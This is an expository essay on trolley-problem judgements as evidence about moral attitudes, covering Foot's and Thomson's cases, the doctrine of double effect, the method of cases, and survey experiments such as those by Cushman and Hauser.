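# Trolley-Problem Judgements as Evidence about Human Moral Attitudes

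## The trolley cases and the two questions asked of them

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may kill one person to save several others. It is named after a set of short imaginary cases, most of them about a runaway trolley (a tram) that will kill five people unless someone does something that kills one. People tend to approve of the killing in some cases and condemn it in others, even though the numbers of lives lost and saved are the same. The British philosopher Philippa Foot published the best-known early case in 1967, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in 1976. Psychologists later used the cases in experiments. The trolley cases are the most famous examples of sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person or a few would prevent greater harm to others.

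As Lillehammer points out in *The Trolley Problem*, the puzzle proper begins only when we compare two cases in which the harms are equal but most people judge the cases differently.

### The standard cases

**Foot's driver.** Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. Foot took it that we say without hesitation that he should steer towards the one. She set him beside a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed, and there she expected most of us to be appalled. (One might reply that the judge corrupts the law. Foot therefore supposed instead that a private individual kills the innocent man and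 passes him off as the criminal, and she found the idea just as horrifying.)

**Transplant.** Foot also mentioned killing someone for spare parts, and Thomson (1985) developed the idea into a full case in *The Trolley Problem*. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up, but he declines to give up his life. Everyone Thomson asked said the surgeon may not cut him up.

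**Switch.** The driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from the five and onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson judged that the bystander may throw it, and most people agree. The change of agent matters because a driver who does nothing kills the five by driving his trolley into them, whereas a bystander who does nothing merely lets them die. The bystander therefore has the same choice as the surgeon, between killing one and letting five die, yet the usual verdicts on the two cases differ.

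**Footbridge.** You are standing on a footbridge over the track, next to a man large enough to stop the trolley. The only way to save the five is to shove him over the railing into the trolley's path. Everyone Thomson asked said no to this as well. Experimenters often adjust the details. In the version used by Joshua Greene and his colleagues, reprinted in Greene's *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016), the man is a workman with a large, heavy backpack, and it takes their combined weight to stop the trolley.

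**Loop** adds some track to Switch so that the side track circles back and rejoins the main one. The man on the side track is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If he were not there, it would continue around the loop and hit the five from the other side. Thomson admitted that some people feel more discomfort here than in Switch, but she could not believe that a bit of extra track makes a major moral difference. She concluded that the bystander may still turn the trolley, though this is the least secure of the five verdicts.

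Two features of the wording affect what an answer means. The first is the difference between "may" and "must", which Thomson separated. Everybody she asked about the driver said that he may turn the trolley. Some said that morality requires it, while others rejected this and felt uneasy about his turning it at all. Answers about whether the act is permissible therefore do not show whether people think it a duty, much less whether they would do it. The second feature is certainty. Respondents are told that the one will die, the five will live, and nothing else will work. Of 664 people who took part in one of the experiments in Greene's reprinted paper, 31 reported that they could not or would not suspend disbelief, and the researchers excluded their answers.

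### One pair of verdicts, two problems

Most people judge that turning the trolley in Switch is permissible and that pushing the man in Footbridge is wrong. One question is what in the two stories, and in people's minds, produces the different judgements. Greene calls this the descriptive trolley problem, and it is a question for psychology. The other question, the normative trolley problem, is whether these judgements are correct, and if so why.

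An answer to the descriptive problem may not help with the normative one. Suppose people object to Footbridge largely because the agent has to push the victim with his own muscles. That could correctly explain their objection and still seem a weak justification for it. Greene imagines a friend calling from the tracks for moral advice, and doubts that anyone would reply that it depends on whether the friend has to push the man or can use a switch.

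The descriptive problem can also remain even if the normative one rests on a mistake. According to Lillehammer, Thomson later changed her mind and denied that the bystander may turn the trolley. If she was right the second time, intervening is wrong in both Switch and Footbridge, and there is no moral difference between them to justify. A philosopher who thinks that we should always minimise deaths, other things being equal, also denies the difference, but approves of intervening in both cases. Neither position explains why most people answer yes to Switch and no to Footbridge.

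Still, people who work on the normative problem usually need some answer to the descriptive one. They start by assuming that our reactions to the cases are mostly correct, so they have to find out what we are reacting to. Greene describes two possible results. On reflection, the features we respond to may seem to be ones we ought to respond to, in which case a psychological finding of the form "people judge an act acceptable if and only if..." can be rewritten almost directly as a moral principle. Or the features may seem irrelevant, which gives us a reason to trust the verdicts less. Greene believes that the second has happened and that it favours utilitarianism. Many philosophers disagree, but one can accept his division of the problem without accepting his conclusion.

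### Utilitarianism, deontology and double effect

Writers on the trolley problem usually sort the answers using two kinds of ethical theory. Consequentialists hold that whether a choice is right depends only on how good its results are. Utilitarians are consequentialists who equate that goodness with welfare, understood as pleasure, happiness, the satisfaction of desires or something else, and who conventionally add up or average everyone's share. Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes familiar versions of this view, on which a person may not commit certain wrongs even to prevent other people from committing a larger number of the same wrongs.

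Transplant and Footbridge are stock objections to consequentialism. If only the number of lives saved and lost matters, the surgeon ought to cut up the young man, and most people find this monstrous. Switch is much less useful for telling consequentialists from deontologists, since many deontologists also think that the bystander may turn the trolley. Refusing to push in Footbridge does not prove that someone is a deontologist either. Some consequentialists judge acts by asking which rules or character traits have the best results, and they can condemn the push on the ground that a rule against killing innocent people does more good than harm. Psychologists usually call accepting the sacrifice the "utilitarian response", whether or not the person believes in utilitarianism or has heard of it.

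Philosophers commonly trace the doctrine of double effect to what Thomas Aquinas wrote about killing in self-defence. The doctrine distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect. A harm is a means if the agent's plan works only through it, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but does not need it. Foot states the doctrine as the claim that we may sometimes knowingly bring about as a side effect what we may not aim at, either as an end or as a means. She points out that if the man on the track finds a foothold in the side of the tunnel and survives, the tram driver does not jump down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge, however, needs his victim dead, and must find another way to kill him if hanging fails.

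The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists four conditions found in traditional versions of the doctrine. The act itself must be good or morally indifferent. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The good effect must not come about by means of the bad one. The agent must have a reason serious enough to justify allowing the bad effect. On the usual reading, Switch meets all four conditions. Moving a trolley from one track to another is indifferent in itself, the bystander wants to save the five, they survive because the trolley has gone elsewhere, and five lives are at stake against one. Footbridge fails the third condition, because the five survive only if the trolley hits the man.

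Thomson offers a test for whether the agent uses the one person as a means: if that person vanished just before the agent acted, could the agent still save the five? He could in Switch, but not in Transplant, Footbridge or Loop. This is why philosophers use Loop to test whether the distinction between means and side effects can support the moral conclusions that the doctrine of double effect draws from it.

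The doctrine does not excuse every harm that an agent merely foresees, though people often take it to be that lenient. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous. They did not want anyone to die, and their profits did not depend on the deaths, but earning a living is not nearly a good enough reason, and she counts them as murderers. The doctrine also has a well-known weakness. The person on the footbridge might plead that he needed only the man's bulk on the track, and that the death was an unfortunate side effect. Foot thought such pleas ridiculous. She compared them to those of trapped cavers who dynamite a man stuck in the exit and then explain that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces. But she also conceded that defenders of the doctrine will find it hard to say where the line falls between intended and merely foreseen harm, and according to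 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has clearly solved this problem since.

### What a person says, cares about and does

Suppose a woman answers on a questionnaire that the bystander may turn the trolley. Some years later she is standing beside a real lever as a trolley approaches, but she freezes and five people die.

Her tick expressed a judgement, which is an answer about a particular case. What she did at the lever counts as an act, and there she did not turn the trolley. The two need not contradict each other, since she said only that the bystander may turn the trolley, and a person can consistently think something permissible and be unwilling to do it.

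A moral attitude is a lasting disposition to judge, feel or act in certain ways. The woman may have a deep aversion to causing a death with her own hands, which the questionnaire did not bring out because no one would die from her answer. Or she may have no such aversion and simply have panicked. We cannot tell which from one answer and one failure to move, so we would want to know how she responds to other cases and on other days.

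Her values are a separate matter. A value here is something she considers important and, on reflection, would want to guide her conduct, such as saving as many lives as possible or never choosing who is to die. If she is later ashamed of having frozen, that is some evidence that her values agree with her tick and that fear kept her from acting on them. If she is relieved, we may have learned rather little about her from the tick.

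Researchers can study judgements or behaviour, and the two call for different experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes a behavioural experiment in which researchers arranged for some people to find a dime in a pay phone, then measured how far each person went to help someone who seemed to be in need. Most trolley studies examine judgements by asking participants to read a story and answer a question. This is cheap and safe, and it lets researchers control every word, but they need a further argument to infer participants' attitudes, values or likely conduct from their answers.

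### Why anyone would collect the answers

One reason to study trolley judgements is to learn how moral thinking works. For this purpose, the participants don't have to be right. A verdict that depends on an irrelevant detail can teach a psychologist as much as a wise one, much as optical illusions teach us about vision.

Another reason is that philosophers rely on such verdicts when they argue for and against theories. "Everybody to whom I have put this case" is a report of an informal survey, and a larger and more careful survey might contradict it. Experimental philosophers test claims of this kind with the methods of psychology. Some treat people's judgements as material that a good theory should accommodate and explain. Others try to show that the judgements vary with morally irrelevant things, such as the order in which people read the cases, and conclude that philosophers should stop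 relying on these judgements. Surveys can prove only so much for either group, because a moral theory is supposed to guide people as well as describe them, and its defenders can always answer that the majority is wrong.

The most practical reason is that the designers of a self-driving car may have to decide in advance what it should do when every available manoeuvre endangers someone, and they may naturally want to know what the public would prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a car on a cliffside road that comes round a sharp corner to find a crowded school bus in its lane, and could sacrifice its own passengers to avoid the collision. This case only partly resembles Switch, so a person's approval of turning the trolley does not tell the designers what the car should do. The bystander in Switch is a stranger to all six people and has no special duty to any of them,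 whereas a car's passengers may have paid for it and may reasonably expect it to protect them. The people around the car have also accepted different amounts of risk, since drivers accept some by driving and pedestrians may have accepted none.

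## Philosophers' own judgements as evidence

Philosophers were the first to use trolley judgements as evidence, and they mostly used their own. They call the procedure the method of cases. You propose a principle and work out what it implies about a particular case. Then you think about the case without the principle and see whether you agree with that implication. If you don't, you change the principle (or, less often, your judgement) and start again.

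*Trolleyology as First Philosophy* describes how Baltzly takes new students through a series of cases. In the first, a lifeguard can rescue either one drowning swimmer or five others. Students typically agree that he should rescue the five, because that saves more people. In the second, he can reach the five in time only by driving over a hiker trapped under a fallen tree limb. Large majorities say he should not, so the numbers alone cannot explain their judgements, and students soon suggest that killing is worse than letting die. In the third, a woman secretly has an antidote that would save a poisoned man. If she keeps quiet, he will die and his organs will save five other patients. She would kill nobody by keeping quiet, yet many students say she should hand over the antidote, so they add that one must not intend a death.

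Comparing a principle with a judgement about a case tests the principle only if the judgement was not derived from it. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen calls such a judgement an intuition, meaning that the person does not infer it from anything else. An intuition need not be a gut reaction. He compares it to judging a work of art, which may take a lot of looking and some knowledge of history, although nobody deduces the verdict from premises.

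### Three principles and five cases

Foot used the method against the doctrine of double effect. Butterfill (2021), in *Lecture 06*, describes two of her cases. In one, a patient needs the whole supply of a scarce drug, and five other patients each need a fifth of it. We let the one die and treat the five. In the other, a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. Neither death would help save the five, so both are side effects. Double effect therefore gives no reason to treat the cases differently, but Foot thought they were surely different. She concluded that our duties not to injure people outrank our duties to help them. Refusing a patient the drug is only a failure to help, whereas filling his room with fumes injures him.

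Thomson thought that Switch refuted this ranking. In 1985 she proposed that an agent may make something that already threatens five people threaten one person instead, as long as the means he uses do not infringe any important right of that person. The table shows what each principle implies.

| Case | Thomson's verdict in 1985 | Foot's ranking | Double effect | Thomson's 1985 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
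| Foot's driver | May turn | May turn: he kills either way, and one is fewer | May turn: the death is a side effect | May turn: he diverts an existing threat |
| Switch | May turn | May not: he would kill one to avoid letting five die (clash) | May turn: the death is a side effect | May turn: he diverts an existing threat |
| Footbridge | May not push | May not: he would kill one to avoid letting five die | May not: the man is a means | May not: shoving the man infringes his rights |
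| Transplant | May not operate | May not: she would kill one to avoid letting five die | May not: the young man is a means | May not: nothing that threatens the five comes to threaten him |
| Loop | May turn | May not: he would kill one to avoid letting five die (clash) | May not: the man is a means (clash) | May turn: he diverts an existing threat |

Foot's ranking does not settle what the driver may do, because he kills somebody whatever he does. The obvious addition is that killing five is worse than killing one, which Thomson also tested. Suppose the transplant surgeon poisoned his five patients to inherit from them, and now repents. If they die, he will have killed five people, whereas if he cuts up the young man to save them, he will have killed only one. He still may not cut up the young man. One can save the addition by restricting it to a choice between two things the agent could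 do now, each of which would kill. The driver faces such a choice, but the surgeon does not, because he gave the poison in the past.

Loop is the only one of the table's five cases that counts against double effect, and its verdict is the least secure. Kauppinen regards that verdict as a good reason to reject the doctrine but does not call it a refutation, since even a competent judge of cases can be wrong. The case against the doctrine is stronger than the table suggests, however, because Foot's gas case, which has no looping track, also counts against it. So does Baltzly's case of the hiker, whose death does nothing to help the lifeguard reach the swimmers.

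Thomson's rule fits all five verdicts, but she knew the verdicts before she wrote the rule, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. *Case Study 2* (2007), a handout for a philosophy seminar, gives a case she had not used, devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm. Five people are sitting on a giant Lazy Susan (a turntable), and a trolley that nobody can divert is heading for it. We can push the Lazy Susan round to move them out of the way, but it will hit a bystander and kill him. The trolley never threatens the bystander, so Thomson's rule does not permit us to push. Critics allege that this clashes with our intuitions.

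### How Thomson used other people's answers

The first half of the rule came from comparing two more hospital cases. In one, a ceiling is about to fall on five patients, and we can hold it up only by running a machine whose fumes will kill a sixth. In the other, lethal fumes from the building next door are drifting towards five patients, and we can deflect the fumes towards one. Thomson judged that we may not run the machine but may deflect the fumes. The numbers are the same in both cases and the one person's death is a side effect, but running the machine creates a new danger, while deflecting the fumes only moves an existing one. She admitted that it was not clear to her why there should be a moral exception for moving a danger. She accepted the exception partly because it matched her intuitions about the cases.

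Footbridge then forced her to add the second half. Someone who shoves the man also makes the trolley threaten one person instead of five, so the exception on its own would let him shove. But shoving a person infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm. Turning a trolley onto a track infringes nobody's rights if by some miracle the trolley misses. (What if the man is leaning on the handrail and you only have to wobble it? Thomson replied that the means include everything you have to succeed in doing, and you have to succeed in toppling him.)

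Up to this point, Thomson had relied mostly on her own judgements. She then imagined that the bystander in Switch needs a sharp tool to work the switch, and that the only one within reach is a nailfile belonging to the man on the side track. Taking it infringes his property rights. Thomson did not find it obvious that the bystander may go ahead, but other people told her that he clearly may. She supposed they were right and changed the rule so that only stringent rights count.

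In another disagreement, however, Thomson kept her own verdict. In this case, the side track is a dead end that nobody has used for ten years. The Mayor has put picnic tables on it and invited convalescents from the city hospital to eat there, guaranteeing that no trolley will ever come that way. One of them is having lunch there when the runaway trolley appears, and the Mayor is standing by the switch. Thomson thought it clear that the Mayor may not turn the trolley. To her "great surprise", some people thought he may, and she concluded that they took the convalescent's right less seriously than she did.

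Both moves are acceptable in a paper about what is permissible, because she was looking for the truth about the Mayor's case, and other people's opinions were only one guide to it.

### When "we judge" is a claim about a population

A theorist who wants to explain people's responses cannot treat the Mayor case like that. She has to explain the disagreement too, even if she finds one side's answer surprising or wrong. She may exclude people who misread the story, but she must identify them without relying on whether their answers fit her principle.

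She also has to say whose answers she means. *Case Study 2* collects the expressions that Foot and Thomson used for their evidence, including "My intuition tells me that", "We have strong intuitions", "Most people, I think, would feel" and "here it seems plain". The first is a report about the author, the third is a guess about most of humanity, and the last is a claim about the act itself. The differences matter little if the reader agrees with the verdict, but a claim about what most people would feel has to be checked by asking them. Thomson did not report how many people she had asked about Footbridge, or who they were. The people she thanks include participants in law school workshops at Yale and Toronto, who are hardly a cross-section of the public.

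Kauppinen cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers as showing that most philosophers would turn the trolley in Switch but would not push the man. Kauppinen adds that many studies find the same among ordinary people. But Di Nucci, in *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*, reports that in his own studies the intuition in favour of turning was neither widespread nor stable. Further reflection on the cases can't settle how common or stable the intuition is.

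Even solid agreement doesn't show what people are agreeing about. If a population's answers match the doctrine of double effect, its members may have something like that doctrine in mind, or they may be reacting to another feature of the cases that happened to vary along with it. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* argues that researchers have underestimated how hard it is to infer what lay people believe from the distinctions philosophers draw.

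The remaining requirement is that an explanation correctly predict the answers to cases that nobody used in building it. Anyone can add clauses to a principle until it fits every case so far, and Thomson made each of her remarks about handrails and nailfiles after the case that called for it. She did suggest a test of prediction, though. She conceded that the idea of "the same threat" is vague, but said it would be enough if the cases in which we are unsure whether it applies are also those in which we are unsure whether the agent may proceed, which a questionnaire could check.

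### Reflective equilibrium and Thomson's change of mind

Moral philosophers are free to revise their judgements about cases, through a method called reflective equilibrium. As Voorhoeve explains in *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, a person works back and forth between her judgements about cases and the principles she thinks govern them, revising either where necessary, until they are consistent and some of them support or explain others. She may reject a judgement because it fits badly with everything else.

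Philosophers don't always give their judgements equal initial weight. Kauppinen mentions Jeff McMahan's case of a careful driver who is about to kill a pedestrian in a freak accident. McMahan thinks the pedestrian is permitted to kill the driver in self-defence, which fits his theory of when people are liable to harm. But he refuses to claim this as a triumph, because most of us have only weak intuitions about the case and need a theory to guide us.

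John Rawls thought that a theorist deciding whether to drop a widely shared judgement should rely on considered judgements, the ones that survive reflection. *The independence of medical ethics* finds this not altogether satisfactory, since people are good at reasoning their way to what they already wanted to believe. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* proposes a heavier burden of proof for the theorist. If most people are strongly disposed to act in some way, to criticise those who don't, and to criticise those who fail to criticise them, and remain so with full information and time to reflect, this is prima facie evidence that a valid moral principle influences them. A theorist may still call them mistaken, but she has to explain how they came to make the mistake.

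Thomson's change of mind about Switch, in *Turning the Trolley* (2008), is the best-known example of a dropped judgement. Kauppinen names her as the most notable exception to the consensus among philosophers that one may redirect the threat. She already had misgivings in 1985, when she wrote that the man on the side track did not volunteer his life; "the bystander volunteered it for him" and made him bear the burden of the rescue. But she concluded then that turning the trolley is permissible even though it wrongs the man.

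If we change the Switch verdict in the table from "may" to "may not", Foot's ranking no longer conflicts with it, but double effect and Thomson's 1985 rule now do, because both permit the bystander to turn the trolley. The Loop verdict presumably changes too, since it would be odd to forbid turning the trolley in Switch but allow it in Loop. Foot's ranking, which had done worst, then fits all five cases. Di Nucci makes the related point that double effect solves the trolley problem only if killing the one in Switch is permissible.

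To a psychologist, Thomson's change of mind is one respondent changing her answer. If most people continue to say that the bystander may turn the trolley, Foot's ranking still fails to explain their judgement, however good Thomson's reasons were.

### Whether philosophers need experiments

In *The Armchair and the Trolley*, Kahane argues that moral philosophers and psychologists can't ignore each other's work. Ethicists who start from intuitions and look for the principles implicit in them are already making psychological assumptions. Kahane assumes that these intuitions are reliable and argues that psychological evidence should therefore play a surprisingly large part in justifying moral principles.

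Suppose, for example, that a philosopher says we condemn the push in Footbridge because the agent uses the man as a means, and cites this as support for a principle against using people. Suppose experiments then show that people who condemn the push barely respond to that feature and respond strongly to another. All her verdicts may still be correct. But if these people are good judges of right and wrong, their reactions are evidence that the other feature matters, and she has lost her support for the principle.

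Kamm describes using introspection to identify what she is reacting to. She imagines herself deeply into a case, reaches a verdict, and asks herself why, and her "inner eye" settles on one factor. In an interview with Voorhoeve, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that her confidence reminded him of people under post-hypnotic suggestion, who open a window because somebody clapped and explain that the room felt warm. He also described an experiment that asked people how much compensation to award a man shot in the arm during a robbery. The median award was $100,000 higher if he had been in an unfamiliar shop because his usual one was closed. That detail clearly affected the awards, yet people do not think it is a good reason to award more.

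Voorhoeve objected that philosophers go beyond introspection and check whether the factor also makes a difference in other cases. Kahneman answered that this is itself a limitation. A philosopher always has two or more cases in view, whereas in everyday life people meet problems one at a time, and they may judge a case differently when they have nothing to compare it with. Nobody who saw both versions of the robbery would have paid more when the shop was unfamiliar. To a moral philosopher, that sounds like a reason to compare cases, and Kahneman partly agreed. But he thought it better to give different cases to different groups when the aim is to find out how people ordinarily respond.

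Armchair psychology can also be wrong. Kamm describes a traveller who can save a drowning child by putting the $500 she is carrying into a machine that works the rescue equipment. The child is either in a pond beside her or in a distant part of the country. Kamm argued that nearness makes us feel a stronger obligation in the first case, and that it also matters morally. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer denies that it matters morally. According to Butterfill, both sides had assumed that distance influences people's judgements, and in 2013 Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann produced substantial evidence that it does not. The apparent effect came from factors that usually accompany distance, such as whether the victim belongs to one's own group and how much good one's help would do.

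Not every argument from cases is vulnerable to this. Butterfill thinks Foot's was, because she said she was looking for the currents "that are pulling us back and forth" and drew conclusions about what determines our answers. The lecture slides *Thomson’s Other Method of Trolley Cases* instead reconstruct Thomson's 1976 argument using the moral premises that the driver and the surgeon differ in a morally relevant way and that the driver and a passenger who takes over from him do not. A survey cannot directly refute a premise about moral relevance, but it could weaken someone's grounds for accepting the premise if they accepted it only because it seemed right and the survey revealed a bad reason why it seemed right.

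Kauppinen defends philosophers' use of their own judgements about cases by arguing that their training should reduce three kinds of error. A person can misunderstand the case, be swayed by an irrelevant detail, or understand the case but lack the competence to judge it. Experimenters have found that the order of the cases affects philosophers too, but Kauppinen replies that answering a bare questionnaire is nothing like philosophical work, in which one considers a case with a specific hypothesis and its rivals in mind. He admits that he would finish an anonymous survey as fast as possible. He also points out that philosophers criticise each other mercilessly. If someone condemned the push in Footbridge but approved of dropping the man through a trapdoor by remote switch, colleagues would soon demand a relevant difference between the two.

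Kauppinen acknowledges a weakness in this defence. Regina Rini pointed out to him that philosophers should judge best when the competing theories are fresh in their minds, but this is often when they are most likely to be biased towards a theory they already hold. He is also not convinced that there is any way to test for expertise in judging cases except by using one's own judgement about the judgements of others.

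If Kauppinen is right about the training, philosophers' verdicts are better evidence about what is permissible but worse evidence about what people in general think. He counts it as an error to object to Footbridge because of the physical contact. But if millions of people object for that reason, that is a fact about human moral attitudes, and a psychologist who asked only people trained to ignore the contact would miss it. His defence also does not answer Kahane, because a trained judge can be right about every case and still misidentify what she is responding to.

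### Are the cases too strange?

Some philosophers, such as Guy Crain, would rather not use trolley cases at all. *Three problems with using the trolley dilemma in moral philosophy* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) summarises his objections. The cases concern rare emergencies, and so neglect most of moral life, such as kindness and civic duties. They leave the agent anonymous, and readers imagine someone like a young, able-bodied man. They also present a clear choice between distinct options, whereas much of what we do is automatic and depends on habit, mood and surroundings.

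*In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood 2025) answers that Crain has misunderstood what the cases are for. A philosopher typically uses one as a counterexample, to show readers that they do not believe something they thought they believed. Transplant is aimed at the belief that we may kill one person to save five. It does not need to resemble an ordinary decision, just as a randomised drug trial does not need to resemble a conversation between doctor and patient. The trial improves the doctor's beliefs, which she then uses in the conversation.

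Some philosophers argue that extreme cases can be useful for everyday ethics. Their example is Peter Unger's story of Bob, who has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti and parked it just beyond a railway siding. He can divert a train onto the siding and lose the car, or let the train crush a child. Bob keeps the car, and nearly everyone finds this monstrous. Few of us will be in Bob's position, but many of us believe that morality cannot demand large sacrifices for strangers, and that belief affects what we give to charity each month.

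They doubt that readers all imagine the same sort of person as the anonymous agent, and say it would not matter if readers did. A reader who pictures George Clooney as the surgeon can still see that he must not cut up the young man. To make the point, they write a version of the case that reads like a parody, in which they describe Sara, a divorced mother of two with student loans and a strained relationship with her parents, and ask whether she should murder a bystander for his organs.

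The reply works for counterexamples, which need only make a reader notice a conflict among her own beliefs. It is much less help to someone using the same cases to learn about attitudes. Stoner and Swartwood agree that the cases do not model real decisions, and they call it a gross abuse to argue from an imaginary ticking bomb to torture by real governments, so they offer no support for predicting a person's likely conduct from her answer to Footbridge. They also say that most readers, whatever their background, reach the intended verdict on Transplant, which is again a claim about a population. And if two respondents imagine very different agents, a survey may be combining answers to different questions.

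Singer goes further and questions whether we should test moral theories against intuitions at all. *The independence of medical ethics* quotes his argument that many of our moral intuitions were shaped by our parents and teachers, who were either religious believers or had themselves learned from believers. Butterfill cites him for the claims that psychology can undermine the project of reflective equilibrium and remove objections to systematic theories such as utilitarianism. On this view, our horror at Transplant is something for psychologists to explain, and utilitarians need not worry that their theory conflicts with it.

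This seems too quick as an argument against particular intuitions. Learning something from one's parents does not make it false, and many people learned that way that everyone's suffering matters, a belief utilitarians want to keep. But Singer and Kahane, who hold opposite views on how far we can trust intuitions, both have reason to want to know where the intuitions come from.

### What the proposals predict

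Read as claims about what people will say, the philosophers' proposals turn into hypotheses that an experimenter could test:

- If Foot's ranking explains our answers, more people will let the driver turn the trolley than will let a bystander do it.
- If double effect explains them, people will approve less when the plan needs the victim than when it does not, with everything else equal. Approval should be lower in Loop than in Switch. It should be about as high for Foot's gas as for Switch.
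- If Thomson was right in 1985, the extra track in Loop will make no major difference, and people will approve of deflecting fumes that are already drifting towards five patients much more often than of running a machine that produces them.
- Her clause about rights implies that approval will depend on how serious a right the agent infringes on the way. Borrowing the nailfile should cost the bystander little support and shoving the man should cost him a great deal. Wobbling the handrail should be no more popular than shoving.
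- Unease about turning the trolley and the denial of any duty to turn it should go together in the same respondents, as Thomson reported of the people she asked.
- If Kahneman is right about comparisons, people who see only one case will sometimes answer it differently from people who see it beside another.
- Kauppinen predicts that order and wording will influence philosophers less the more closely an experiment resembles ordinary philosophical reflection, and less where the intuition is strong. He expects the verdict on Footbridge to hold up better than the verdict on Switch.

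## Surveys that change one feature of a case at a time

Switch and Footbridge make a poor experiment on their own because they differ in too many ways. In Footbridge, the agent needs the victim to stop the trolley, stands beside him, touches him and uses his own strength to push him. The agent also creates a new threat, whereas the bystander in Switch only redirects an existing one. Any of these differences could explain why people condemn the push. To find out which, researchers write minimal pairs, stories that differ in only one feature. If people judge the two stories differently, that feature is the likely cause.

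Researchers can test whether people's judgements fit a philosopher's principle by using a minimal pair, two cases that differ only in the feature that matters under the principle. To test double effect, for instance, they write two stories with the same action, victim and number of people saved, but make the victim necessary to the plan in only one. They then check whether fewer people approve of the action in that story.

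### What a two-by-two design can show

A feature may matter only in combination with another. Experimenters can detect this with a factorial vignette design, but not with a single pair of cases. They write vignettes, which are short stories that participants read and judge, combining every version of one feature with every version of the other. Two features with two versions each therefore give four stories. The percentages below are invented and stand for the share of people who say the act is permissible.

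| | Victim harmed as a side effect | Victim harmed as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **No personal force** | 80% (turn the trolley with a switch) | 70% (drop a man through a trapdoor with a switch) |
| **Personal force** | 80% (knock a man off a narrow bridge while running to the switch) | 30% (push a man into the trolley's path) |

A feature's main effect is the difference it makes to approval, averaged over the other feature. Approval averages 80% when the harm is a side effect and 50% when it is a means, so the main effect of means is 30 points. Approval averages 75% without personal force and 55% with it, so the main effect of personal force is 20 points. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Making the harm a means lowers approval by 10 points without personal force and by 50 points with it, and the interaction is the 40-point difference between those drops.

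The main effect of 30 points does not match the difference in either row, so reporting it alone would mislead people about both trapdoors and pushing. Testing only Switch and Footbridge would be even more misleading, because a researcher would see only the 80% and the 30% in opposite corners of the table. Means would explain the whole gap between them if the trapdoor had also scored 30% and the collision had stayed at 80%, whereas force would explain it if the trapdoor had scored 80% and the collision 30%.

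The experimenter also has to decide whether each participant sees one story or several. Kahneman's suspicion that comparison changes the answers has some support. In Bartels's (2008) experiments, when people rated a decision to harm by itself, their approval depended partly on how far they endorsed moral rules. When they rated both options together, the total amount of harm influenced them, but whether the harm was done or allowed did not. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2016) found that people judge Switch and Footbridge more consistently when they consider the two at the same time. Both results support Kahneman's advice to give different cases to different groups.

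### Action, intention and contact

*An empirical study of moral intuitions* (Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen, 1993), one of the early experiments, varied far more than the philosophers had. University students answered a questionnaire with two dilemmas in which the people who would live or die changed. Their answers depended most on whether the potential victims were human, whether they were Nazis and whether they were the respondent's relatives. Social contract and the number of people had the next largest effects. The difference between acting and not acting had a significant but weak effect.

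Such a ranking depends on which features the experimenters choose to vary, and almost any feature will seem to have a weak effect compared with whether someone is a Nazi. According to a summary of this research by MIT OpenCourseWare (1999), respondents' stated personal beliefs did not correlate with their answers to the dilemmas. The researchers concluded that moral intuition lies deeper than personal belief. One could equally conclude that the answers are a poor guide to what a person believes, since the lack of correlation is consistent with both views.

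Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, kept the victims anonymous and wrote 18 minimal pairs, six for each of three principles:

- **Action:** harm caused by acting is worse than the same harm caused by failing to act.
- **Intention:** harm as a means is worse than the same harm as a side effect.
- **Contact:** harm caused by touching the victim is worse than the same harm caused without touching him.

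The analysed answers came from 332 website visitors, mostly from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. A quarter had some formal education in moral philosophy. Each visitor rated 32 scenarios on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

Four of the scenarios show how the pairs worked. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, and the man's body slows a runaway boxcar and saves five people. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but doesn't. Participants rated Jeff's omission 0.70 points more permissible than Evan's act. Frank pushes the man off with his hands, and participants rated his push 1.07 points less permissible than Evan's act. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. Participants rated Dennis's act 0.50 points more permissible than Evan's.

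The predicted difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs, so all three features affect judgements. But most of the effects of intention were small. Cushman and colleagues measured each effect by dividing the average difference within a pair by the standard deviation of those differences. Five of the six intention pairs had effects between 0.15 and 0.29, and the other had an effect of 0.70. The average can fit double effect even when many individual judgements do not. In one pair, the average gap was only 0.24 of a point. People rated in whole points, so most of those 332 participants can't have rated the means case lower unless others rated it higher.

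### The dispute over Loop

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, used the same website to survey a much larger group. About 5,000 people from 120 countries, most of them American, judged the dilemmas discussed here. Each person answered three dilemmas and a control question, but the researchers compared only the answers to the first dilemma each person saw, so that earlier dilemmas could not influence them.

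In their version of Switch, 89% of respondents said it was permissible for Denise, a passenger, to turn a train onto a side track. In their version of Footbridge, only 11% said it was permissible to shove a man off the footbridge. These results confirmed Thomson's impression of what people think, in a far larger sample than she could have asked, but did not show which of the many differences between the cases was responsible.

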